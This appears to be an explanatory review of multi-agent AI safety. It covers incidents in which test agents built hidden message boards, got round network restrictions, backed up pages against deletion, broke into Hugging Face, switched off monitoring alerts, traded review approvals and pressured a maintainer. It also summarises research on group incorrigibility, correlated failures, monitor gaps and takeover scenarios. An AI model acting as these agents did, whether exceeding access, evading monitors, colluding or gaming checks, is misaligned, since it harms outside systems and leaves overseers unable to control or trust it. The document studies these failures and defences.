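The agents first posted on the wiki on 24 May, starting with lists of useful links. In mid-June, activity rose sharply and they began to message each other directly. One agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup whose name would come last. Another posted a way around a network restriction, and 14 minutes later a third agent reported that the method had worked. The agents also used other sites, including a public test wiki where one had tried to post on 11 May.

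collusion.wiki's researchers believe that OpenAI knew about this. Visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI appeared on the wiki on 21 June, and the agents' posts almost stopped the next day. Neither of the August accounts explicitly mentions the wiki. The timing is good evidence that someone at OpenAI had noticed, but it doesn't show who knew or whether they told the staff who handled the alert on 27 June.

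This group's relation to the one that attacked Hugging Face is uncertain. The collusion.wiki researchers think the two were probably separate swarms. OpenAI staff told METR that the models involved in the attack had tended to improvise message boards of several kinds since at least May. Both could be true, because closely related models could have picked up the same habit in training without the two groups exchanging messages. The researchers could see only what the agents posted, so OpenAI would have to say which models were involved.

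The UK AI Security Institute found similar behaviour when it tested agents with access to the live internet. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of its 122 runs (about 8%). In some cases, agents contacted agents in other runs, as the copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 mentioned earlier had done. Agents from more than one company have therefore found one another without anyone setting up a channel for them.

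### Why it happened

OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The attack may have needed all three, but improvised message boards were not rare. Agents had been using them in different places and for different tasks since May.

Impossible tasks explain why many agents looked for another way to complete them, but not why so few joined the board. If OpenAI spread at least 20,000 agents evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 or more had a task that no model had ever solved. Only about 1,200 agents joined the board, so most of those with an unsolved task either didn't find the board or didn't use it. Agents with more computation to spend on reasoning were more likely to take part, which suggests that persistence mattered too. Some agents in the UK tests overreached on solvable tasks as well.

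OpenAI also believes that the subagent training described earlier, in which its models exchange information through an official tool, made them more inclined to look for other agents when the tool was absent. In one of the research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

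Training for teamwork fits how quickly the agents cooperated and how readily some accepted assignments from a stranger. One OpenAI researcher suggested this explanation to METR, which was not allowed to investigate the model's training. But OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model that lacked the teamwork training, and other parts of training could also have contributed. The model was also learning that breaking out of its environment could earn a reward. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy the original and received full credit. Training for teamwork probably explains the division of labour better than it explains the attack, since only a quarter of the agents in METR's sample had joined because of an assignment or a division of labour.

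OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure the models' full abilities. METR understands that the research model was not a "helpful-only" version, one trained not to refuse. The missing safeguards still seem to have mattered a great deal. In later experiments, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the instructions and scaffold from its consumer products. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI does not report whether the instructions would still work on an agent that had already joined hundreds of others.

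Better monitoring might have stopped the attack, even if it would not have removed the causes. OpenAI's main system for reading its models' reasoning focused on internal programming work and did not cover these tests. The company estimates that the system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But an alert helps only if staff act on it. On 27 June, staff had traced an alert to the message board and let the test continue.

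## Whether a group of agents is more dangerous than its members

Researchers were warning that a group of agents could be unsafe even if its members were safe well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers test the safety of agents one at a time.
2. Some safety properties of single agents do not carry over to groups.
3. Agents now form groups.
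4. Therefore, agents that have passed their tests can form an unsafe group.

The conclusion that unsafe groups can form follows from the premises. It doesn't imply that such groups are common, and some groups may be safer than their members. The products, social networks and incidents described so far strongly support the third premise. The first two are more open to dispute.

### What developers test

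Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) write in *Agentic Microphysics* that safety research has largely studied single models. That was reasonable when a model only answered one person's questions. Published tests still mostly examine single models. Anderson found only two exceptions in the system cards that companies publish with new models: Vending-Bench Arena, and some basic tests of group ability in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. Companies also study groups outside their system cards, as Anthropic did with its swarms, so the first premise describes routine testing better than it describes research as a whole.

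Groups are harder to test than single agents because their behaviour depends on the rules for how agents interact as well as on the model. These rules include who can write to whom, what each agent can see, who acts first and what the agents remember. Pierucci and colleagues propose changing one rule at a time to find out which ones produce harm. That could be very useful, because designers can change a harmful rule. But four rules with three settings each give 81 possible groups, before anyone varies the model or the task. Bariach and Law (2026) likewise argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that building well-behaved models one at a time is not enough, because safety will depend on the world that agents share.

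### Two agents and one off switch

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that two agents can each be corrigible alone but not together.

They start from a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues with one agent and one person. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to decide. It does not know how much the action is worth to the person. The person knows, but sometimes makes the wrong choice. By waiting, the agent benefits from the person's knowledge but risks the person's mistakes. Suppose the agent's belief about the value of the action is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is. Waiting is then the agent's best choice exactly when

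|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

The agent therefore waits when it is unsure and the person is reliable. If σ and β are both 1, it waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

In the two-agent example, each agent controls one advertising campaign, and both answer to the same marketing manager. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other one −0.48. If the other agent is switched off, each agent waits for the manager, though only just, because 0.48 is close to the limit. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 between them, so together they are worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the values of each campaign alone. The table gives the value that the first agent expects, followed by the value that the second expects:

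| | Second agent launches | Second agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| First agent launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If the second agent waits, the first does slightly better by launching (0.41 compared with 0.39). If the first launches, the second does better by launching too (0.10 compared with 0.03). Both therefore launch without asking, although each expects to do much better if both wait. If only one agent waits, the manager could run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

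The formula also explains the change. When the second agent launches, the first agent's campaign changes the total value by 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂ − u₂, or 0.4(u₁ − u₂). The first agent expects this change to be 0.384, slightly less than the 0.48 it expected alone, but the variance falls from 1 to 0.32, which lowers the limit for waiting from 0.5 to 0.16. The manager now has less of the agent's uncertainty to resolve, so asking is no longer worth the risk of a mistake.

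Corrigibility carries over from individual agents to the group when the values of their actions simply add up. The other agent's action then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so it cannot affect the choice between them. This holds for any number of agents, but it can fail if the values depart even slightly from a simple sum. If running both campaigns brought an extra 0.15, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign would expect 0.55, which is over the limit of 0.5.

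An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has an example in which trust matters more. Two countries each have an agent that responds to cyber threats. If both agents wait for approval, each gets 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Agrawal and colleagues call this pair incorrigible because neither agent would want to switch if both were acting. But the same is true if both are waiting. An agent that thinks the other will wait with probability q expects 2 + 4q from waiting and 3 + q from acting, so it should wait if q is at least 1/3. A little trust is enough here, whereas in the advertising example the first agent launches even if it is certain that the other will wait.

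These results disprove the claim that corrigible agents always make a corrigible group. They do not show how often real groups fail in this way. The model has two agents that choose at the same time, cannot communicate, and calculate the expected value of each option, which language models do not reliably do. It also needs an overseer who can make mistakes, because waiting for one who never did would always be at least as good as acting.

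### AI organisations that lose sight of ethics

Experimental evidence also supports the second premise. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how single agents and groups running the same model handled the same twelve jobs. In ten of the jobs, the agents worked as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal. Each of these jobs was based on conduct that a US federal agency had alleged was unlawful, such as discriminatory lending. In the other two, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In every job, the business goal conflicted with ethics. For example, false articles attracted more views, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

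With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. A language model graded the consultancy proposals against the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude, and it scored the single agents 2.92 points higher on a seven-point scale. Part of this difference came from single agents that refused the job and got full marks for ethics, but 2.27 points remained with the refusals removed. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them also preferred the single agents' work, giving it an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the groups' work.

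Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why, and found that the managing agent often left the ethical limits out of its instructions when it split the job into parts. Suppose the history society had ruled out money from property developers, but its orchestrator told a subagent only to find a sponsor. The subagent could do its own job well and still break the society's rule. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow tasks ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. People can also exploit this weakness, as the hacking group GTG-1002 did when it split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking parts for Claude agents to carry out.

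The gap between groups and single agents was much smaller with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in two of the three settings:

| Setting | How far groups fell below single agents on ethics, Opus 4.1 (scale of 0 to 1) | The same gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

On the news task, single agents and groups improved by the same amount with Opus 4.5, so the gap between them remained. The gap was large with Claude Sonnet 4 and mostly absent with two OpenAI models. The OpenAI results are only partly reassuring, because single agents running GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics, and GPT-5-mini often could not send emails in the right format.

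The results support the second premise, since the same model behaved worse in a group, but they also show that a better model can remove most of the difference. The tasks probably make groups look worse than they would in ordinary work, because profit and ethics conflict in every job, and a group that is simply better at making money will tend to score lower on ethics. The structure of the group made little difference across 90 versions of the consultancy, so a company probably couldn't fix the problem just by reorganising the agents.

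### When copies fail together

Groups of agents can also be dangerous because their members fail at the same time. Suppose ten agents each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10²⁰ trials. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together once in 100. The middle row of this table assumes that a tenth of each agent's failures come from a shared cause, such as a misleading file that all ten read:

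| Relation between failures | Chance that at least one agent fails | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| A tenth of failures have a shared cause | 8.7% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Perfectly correlated | 1% | 1 in 100 |

Even a fairly rare shared cause of failure makes it far more likely that all the agents will fail together, but correlation lowers the chance that at least one agent fails. Correlated agents are therefore safer when a single failure would be a disaster, such as when any one agent could leak a password, and more dangerous when people rely on some agents to catch or repair the mistakes of others.

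Several defences can fail for the same reason. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose protecting networks of agents with four layers: market rules, safeguards on each agent, monitoring and regulation. They expect the combination to be robust if the layers mostly fail for different reasons.

It is unclear how strongly serious failures are correlated in practice. Copies of one model often make the same harmless choice, as they did in Anthropic's game experiment. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours, but they were exchanging messages and had similar tasks, so being copies was only one possible reason. Anderson thinks Anthropic took context-dependent misalignment seriously in its August 2026 risk report but underestimated how widely it could appear at once.

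### Whether swarms become more ambitious

Anderson draws four lessons from the past year's incidents: agents that are safe individually are often unsafe as a group, correlated failures make temporary misalignment more dangerous, rogue swarms will tend to have ambitious goals, and trying to prevent one kind of group failure may encourage another.

The claim about ambition is the most speculative. Anderson gives three reasons for it. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it is more likely to recruit others. If agents in a swarm sometimes acquire new goals, the goals that require influence over other agents may spread most. And when developers shut swarms down, the best hidden and most persistent ones survive. For example, OpenAI erased its agents' early message boards when it rebuilt the server, but the agents soon started another.

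The attack on Hugging Face supports this only weakly. The agents looked for help because they were stuck, and they stayed focused on passing a test. Anderson calls the evidence mixed but expects the effect to grow as models improve, because agents with modest goals will get stuck less often. However, better models still cannot complete impossible tasks, so as long as developers set these by mistake, agents with modest goals will have a reason to look for one another.

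Anderson's point that remedies can conflict has more support. Training agents to cooperate may make them more likely to collude. Agents trained to withstand hostile agents may learn to exploit others, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.7. Rewarding each agent for its share of a joint result might encourage it to exaggerate its contribution or hide its work from the others. An agent that learns to ignore pressure from other agents might also become harder for people to correct. Developers need to test for several kinds of group failure at once, or they may reduce one without noticing that they have made another worse.

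### General intelligence from many specialised agents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that it may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that has this ability as a whole although no single agent does. In their example, a company needs a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse trends, and an orchestrator combines the results.

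Tomašev and colleagues argue, mainly on economic grounds, that a network of agents could become generally capable. The most capable model costs too much for most jobs, so they expect companies to use many cheap specialists and software that sends each task to the right one. Shared standards such as MCP and A2A make these agents easier to connect. Nobody would have tested the resulting network as a whole, and people might not notice when it became generally capable. This could happen suddenly if someone introduced a better orchestrator that combined skills the network already had. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups can do but their members cannot do alone.

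The financial report is no longer a very convincing example, because a single agent with a browser and a programming tool could probably do all of it. The paper also cites a limit on the length of tasks most models could complete, which for software was under three hours of human work. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already nearly five hours. As single models improve, the case for a patchwork depends more on cost than on missing skills. Coordination adds to that cost, and in tests by Kim and colleagues, groups did about as well as single agents on average. Still, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika argued again in September 2026, in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, that AGI may arrive through societies of agents.

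If the patchwork idea were right, the argument from groups would be much more serious, because tests of single agents would miss the most capable system in existence as well as some unsafe behaviour.

### Warnings of a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators who worked inside OpenAI, thinks the attack on Hugging Face was more than halfway from the reward hacking publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In that earlier reward hacking, a single agent might edit a test or read an answer file.

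The takeover Cotra has in mind would start inside an AI company. Agents would first set up a hidden operation on the company's computers and weaken the systems meant to detect it. The company would keep supplying computing power and handing more of its work to agents, and each new model would help extend the operation. The agents might eventually control how the company develops AI, at a time when governments and armies depended on its products. In late August 2026, Cotra expected agents to become capable of the first step within about six months. She also fears there may be no clearer warning, because future agents may try to fool human investigators as well as an automated scorer.

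The attack is good evidence for part of this, because it showed that agents could work together for days, tamper with records of their own runs and break into well-defended systems. OpenAI's slow response also makes it more believable that a company could miss a hidden operation. But the later steps require people to keep failing for months or years, and the attack provides little evidence about whether they would. "More than half" is also a judgement with no agreed scale, and agents that could start a hidden operation would not necessarily try to.

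Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar warning in September. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes him as writing that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet in 6 to 12 months with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Cybersecurity experts have questioned whether this is realistic, because the internet runs on many separate systems and such a botnet would need enormous resources.

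A swarm could do great harm without controlling the whole internet, because banks, airlines and businesses depend on a small number of large providers. The experts' objection is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the most dramatic version of the warning than to expect less damage. No such attack is known so far. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority in November, some people suspected AI, but IBTimes UK reports that investigators pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

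### Whether the group is an agent itself

Rao describes the two most extreme interpretations of the attack, one that a machine civilisation had begun and the other that it was an ordinary security failure, with a weak sandbox and exposed passwords.

Morris (2026), a psychologist, is closer to the first view and argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that the agents behaved like a tribe rather than a swarm. Members of a swarm react to their neighbours, as birds do in a flock. Members of a tribe share norms, make sacrifices for the group and create institutions that outlast them. The agents' vetoes, signatures and risky experiments on one another's behalf fit the description of a tribe. METR's findings on motives fit it less well, because most of the attackers seem to have joined mainly to further their own tasks.

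Several writers advise against treating the agents as too human. An essay in War on the Rocks notes that an agent may hide a shortcut only because it expects someone to grade its work, not out of malice or a wish to rebel. It also points out that the agents did not all agree, since some refused to join in what one called "clearly infrastructure hacking". Baronchelli, in *AI: the swarm is here*, calls the episode coordination, "not an awakening", and argues that a group can know and do things together without any member being conscious.

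In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), the philosopher Christian List discusses "group agency", the idea that some collectives, such as companies and states, are best understood as agents with goals of their own. If a swarm were an agent in this sense, it could be misaligned even if each member was only slightly so. Alternatively, contact with the group could make each member worse. Anderson notes that these explanations overlap. The argument from groups holds under either one, because testing agents in isolation would miss the danger.

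### Objections and replies

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not typical. Few of the agents OpenAI launched joined the message board, and those that did may already have been looking for ways to cheat. The evidence suggests that the group may not have given them that motive. But most of the attackers joined in only after one agent had confirmed that the break-in worked, so the group did enable them to do much more harm.

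Another objection is that one agent, left running for long enough, might do everything a group can. Anthropic's search for software flaws gives this some support, because the swarm's advantage per token was small once both methods covered the same code. But a group is faster. Five hundred agents working for 12 hours do 6,000 hours of work, which would take one agent 250 days. The real difference is smaller because much of a swarm's work is duplicated or wasted, but defenders would still have far more time to notice a lone agent. Agents in a group can also direct one another's attention, for instance by suggesting a type of flaw to look for. METR thinks a single agent probably could not have made some of the swarm's progress, although nobody has tested this.

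The best-supported objection is that OpenAI had removed safeguards for the test. In its early experiments, the models were far less likely to break into infrastructure when run with the set-up from its consumer products, so the attack is a poor guide to how often ordinary users' agents would do anything similar. However, safeguards might not stop agents from finding one another. OpenAI's agents also shared answers on a public wiki while doing ordinary research tasks, so communication is probably harder to prevent than hacking.

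Agents in a group write to one another in plain language, which is easier to inspect than the hidden workings of a single model. This let investigators reconstruct much of the attack. But the messages help only if someone reads and understands them, and OpenAI took weeks to grasp the importance of its agents' message boards. A monitor that reads one agent's record at a time can also miss a harmful job that several agents have divided between them. Anderson adds that the messages may become harder for people to follow if agents are trained to communicate with fewer tokens.

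Finally, agents could make a group safer by checking one another, and they sometimes do, as with the veto during the July attack and the warnings about mind viruses. But Shen and colleagues found that when their programming agents reviewed each other's work, they tended to run existing tests and approve it without looking for conflicts with their own work. In one run, an agent proposed a method that would recommend as much misinformation as possible, and the reviewer approved it despite having written a more balanced system itself. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may make agents less careful, because each assumes that ethics is another agent's job.

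Even a careful reviewer catches fewer bad plans when it tends to make the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose a reviewer normally misses 10% of bad plans. If it runs the same model as the planner, and half of the bad plans come from a text that misleads both, it misses all of that half and 10% of the rest, or 55% in total. The objection is right that agents can check one another, but the checks work much better when the reviewer runs a different model and is explicitly told to look for limits that the planner may have dropped.

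## How developers and deployers have changed their practice

In 2023, when most agents were still hobby projects, OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues on running agents safely. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer (the company that builds and runs the agent around the model) could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have not given the agent access to money. Because each can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues wanted people to agree in advance on what each should do.

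"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems", a paper OpenAI published in 2023, suggested seven practices: check that the agent suits the job, restrict its actions and require approval for important ones, give it cautious defaults, let the user see its reasoning and actions, have a second AI system monitor it, make it traceable to a person, and keep a way to switch it off. The paper warned that these would not be enough, and it did not cover how to protect an agent from hijackers. It generally assumed that people would set an agent's goals. By the end of 2026, companies had strengthened several of these practices, often after an incident exposed a weakness.

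### Limiting what an agent can reach

An agent that misjudges its task can do much less harm if it cannot reach anyone else's systems. Shavit and colleagues recommended strong network controls, but doubted that existing sandboxes could contain highly capable agents. OpenAI applied some of this advice to its products. The agent it added to ChatGPT in July 2025 had only limited network access when it ran commands, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI's research systems were less well protected, and the test agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later got out through a server they all shared.

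OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes stricter rules for research. OpenAI now requires a stronger sandbox for any job that runs code written by a model. It has removed shared services that agents might exploit and cut back standing access rights. It has also designed its network so that an agent that breaks into one job or service cannot reach the internet without defeating another safeguard. The strictest rules apply to hacking tests and to Astra, a model that OpenAI was then preparing for release and suspected of having critical hacking ability.

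On 20 September a research model reached the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI then decided to train its most advanced models offline. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents still get browsers and programming tools, but use them on a stored collection of web pages, and that only authorised agents may communicate. This should keep agents away from the public wikis where they had left answers for each other during training. Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

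OpenAI tested the new environment by having teams of agents try to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and reported those in other people's software, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the cause had been fixed in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but that no new version had been released.

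OpenAI concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that a monitor would notice only after the agent had reached the internet.

OpenAI says the work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". One of its security engineers explained on X that training needs many outside tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, who helped write the 2023 advice and has since left OpenAI, told Fortune that cutting data centres off from the internet would practically mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that this was worth it for a company acting alone. OpenAI's measure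 is less drastic, as it isolates the environments where models train, but a competitor that doesn't do this can still work faster.

Ajeya Cotra of METR calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives as the July agents, will look hard for flaws. OpenAI's exercise partly supports her, since its agents found previously unknown flaws. It also shows that a developer can respond by using the new model, which it has before anyone else, to look for flaws before training begins. However, the developer has to find every important flaw, because an agent could escape through any that remain.

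### Human approval, mostly for exceptions

Shavit and colleagues wanted a person to approve any action too important to get wrong, such as a large, irreversible payment. They also worried that users with many approvals to give would become a "rubber stamp". If five agents each ask for approval once a minute, their owner has 12 seconds for each decision. Anthropic's records of Claude Code showed that experienced users have responded by approving fewer actions individually, and developers now design some new products on the assumption that users will do this.

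Super-Agent, a prototype that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released at the end of October 2026, can watch a team's group chat and suggest fixes to its software without anyone summoning it. Its aim, according to the manual quoted in Business Standard's *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026), is to "take as little human attention as possible, and give as much value as possible". Clubic's *Plus besoin de solliciter l'IA à chaque étape* reports that DeepSeek had noticed that users rarely keep track of more than three to five sessions at once. Super-Agent hides the sessions behind a single contact, and people step in only to make a decision or approve a result. At DeepSeek, the agent tries to reproduce every fault mentioned in the chat. It submits a fix if it finds a simple one and otherwise stays silent.

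The team's control therefore lies mostly in the limits it sets beforehand. Help Net Security's *DeepSeek open-sources Super-Agent, a coding agent that watches team chats for work* (2026) explains that the agent starts work when an authorised user asks, or when a rule written by the team covers the case. The host, software outside the model, enforces these lists and rules, so nobody can widen them by posting in the chat. At first the agent only records which less explicit requests it would have accepted, and DeepSeek advises teams to read these records before letting it act on such requests. This is an easy way to find bad judgement, although a few weeks of records may not include the rare request that would do serious damage.

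Merging has weaker protection. By default a person merges the agent's changes, but this default is only an instruction in a prompt, and the host adds no check. Agents can lose track of written instructions during a long job, so a team that wants a person to approve every merge should have the code repository require it.

Supervising by exception works only if the agent recognises exceptions and they arrive at a rate people can handle. Shavit and colleagues describe a company whose loan chatbots normally fail 1% of the time, and a few staff take over when they do. If a shared fault stops every chatbot, those staff have 100 times as many cases. The company would find it hard to justify paying for spare staff until this happened.

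An agent can also put pressure on the person who approves its work. The 2023 advice warned that an agent barred from an action might email someone to persuade them to take it instead. In a similar case during the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Anderson reports, Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Requiring human approval would not have prevented this, because the agent was seeking the maintainer's approval. The maintainer needed to know what the code did and that the request came from an agent in a test.

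### Records of who did what

For less important actions, Shavit and colleagues proposed a ledger of what the agent did, which the user could read afterwards. A ledger slows an agent down much less than asking for approval does, but it suits only actions that someone can still undo. They also suggested giving each agent an identifier linked to its owner, which a bank could demand before dealing with the agent. In many other settings they preferred to keep identification optional, because a universal system would make it easy to monitor how people use AI. They also expected criminals to try to forge identifiers.

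Companies have had trouble with much simpler records. The agents on OpenAI's package server shared one login, so nobody could tell from the login alone which agent had left a message. In another of OpenAI's tests, according to Axios, a model from the same family as Astra used material left behind by earlier agents to create a new administrator login for itself. Anyone reading the server's log afterwards might have seen only an administrator with valid credentials. GitHub credits an automatic merge to whoever switched it on, so by default Super-Agent does not switch on automatic merging under its own account.

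A company can use records of its agents' activity to find out whom they have harmed, even long afterwards. Since July, OpenAI has reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. These warnings let organisations repair their systems, but they may come late, as with the Australian agency that waited 84 days.

On 16 September OpenAI also introduced a framework for publicly reporting such behaviour. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* explains how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases, and came with six reports from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Regular reports should help other developers recognise problems they share. However, the framework is voluntary,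 so OpenAI decides what to publish, and the six reports give little indication of how often its models misbehave. California's lawsuit alleges that the company kept most such cases private.

### Monitoring one agent and monitoring a group

People cannot read everything an agent writes, so Shavit and colleagues suggested having a second AI system read it. They expected the computing bill to roughly double if the same model checks every word. A smaller model would be cheaper but might miss what a more capable agent is doing. They also pointed out that a planted instruction that hijacks the agent might hijack the monitor too.

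OpenAI's current system reduces the computing needed for monitoring by checking in stages. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the first stage looks for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. Reviewer models then read the reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full transcript and decide whether to involve a person. OpenAI put the overhead at about 20% of the computing it monitors.

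To see how the figure can be so low, suppose the first stage adds 2% to the computing used and flags 9% of the activity, and the later stages use twice as much computing as the activity they examine. The total added is 2% + 0.09 × 200% = 20%. This saves computing but lets more cases through, because the later stages never see what the first one misses. If the first stage catches 95% of serious cases and the later ones catch 95% of those, about 10% get through.

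OpenAI now applies this monitoring to all its frontier reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations, and to its staff's use of Codex. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. This makes the old advice to have an off switch more useful, since staff no longer need proof of harm before using it. An hour is still enough time for a group of agents to organise, since they would exchange about 400 messages at the average rate of the July message board's first three hours.

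OpenAI estimates that this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the July break-in. The estimate comes from replaying the agents' recorded activity, during which the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after they escaped their sandbox. The result is encouraging, but the people who built the system knew about the attack, and METR had found little sign that those agents were trying to deceive people. The escape of 20 September is better evidence because it happened live. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

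*Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents have since weakened an internal monitoring system and switched off some of its alerts while doing two coding tasks. OpenAI said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" and was examining whether its models tend to avoid monitoring. The agents may have been avoiding it, or they may have treated the alerts as clutter in code they had been asked to change. In either case, an agent that works on a company's software should not be able to edit the system that monitors it. METR and Redwood Research also reported in October that a pilot review had found several weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified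 this.

Monitoring of groups of agents is less developed. In August, Anderson knew of no monitoring protocol that looked at more than one agent's activity at a time. He cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring agents one at a time fails when someone divides a harmful job among several of them. Suppose one agent lists the staff of a hall, a second drafts a letter in the manager's name, and a third asks the hall's bank about changing its payment details. Each task may look like ordinary office work. A monitor could recognise the fraud only by connecting the three tasks, which requires a record of what each agent passed to the others.

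After its test agents managed to communicate between isolated tasks, OpenAI added checks for models that try to collaborate. These checks should help where all contact is forbidden, but in a product where agents are supposed to work together, the monitor has to assess what they are using that contact to do. Shavit and colleagues raised a related question in 2023, when they asked how a monitor might notice an agent storing information on the internet for a later session.

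Anderson adds that developers should be careful about using a monitor's findings in training. If harmful teamwork still earns a high reward, punishing the cases a monitor catches may teach agents to hide it better.

### Testing agents together before release

The 2023 advice was to test the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use, and it mentioned that some failures would appear only when agents interacted. Published system cards rarely cover this, and the two exceptions mentioned earlier leave large gaps.

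Vending-Bench Arena covers only a few agents in competition. The basic tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 can show whether agents work well together, but not whether they would misuse that ability. Anderson found nothing on how a large group's behaviour changes over time, or on how readily an agent drops its own task for one that a group gives it, which mattered a great deal in July. He argues that a test of one agent might reveal the same bad habit but could not show what a group would do with it.

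Developers are training models to work with other agents. In Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown explains that the company sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other, and encourages them to reach objectives together. In September OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Tests in a system card that involve a model alone, or against a few rivals, provide little evidence of how it would behave in a group of that size.

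Better tests would be expensive, and no developer could run them all. Ten different agents can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, even before anyone varies the task or the number of copies. Some of those agents belong to competitors, who may change them the following week. A developer can still test many copies of its own model, since it controls them and they are likely to meet. OpenAI has shown that it can do this by sending teams to break out of its training environment. That exercise tested the environment's defences, but a release test would also have to measure what agents do when nobody has told them to attack.

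### PyBot and the trade in approvals

Hugging Face, the target of the July attack, ran its own experiment, PyBot, from 5 to 13 November 2026. Hundreds of agents exchanged about 175,000 messages and merged more than 8,500 changes, an average of about one every 90 seconds. A person spending five minutes on each change would have needed more than 700 hours to review them all.

The server blocked an attempt to gain administrator access. A second safeguard, a rule that agents must review one another's work, was much less effective because agents satisfied it by trading approvals.

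The server could refuse because it checked the request against permissions that the agents could not change. An agent therefore gained nothing by promising a favour or finding allies. The review rule, however, left the decision to other agents, each of which wanted approvals for its own changes. Software can count approvals, but the count does not show whether the reviewers read the code.

A simple calculation shows why trading is attractive. Let c be the cost of a careful review, b the value of the approval an agent gets in return for an unread one, p the chance that somebody checks the approval, and L the loss if the check exposes it. Approving without reading pays whenever

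c + b > pL.

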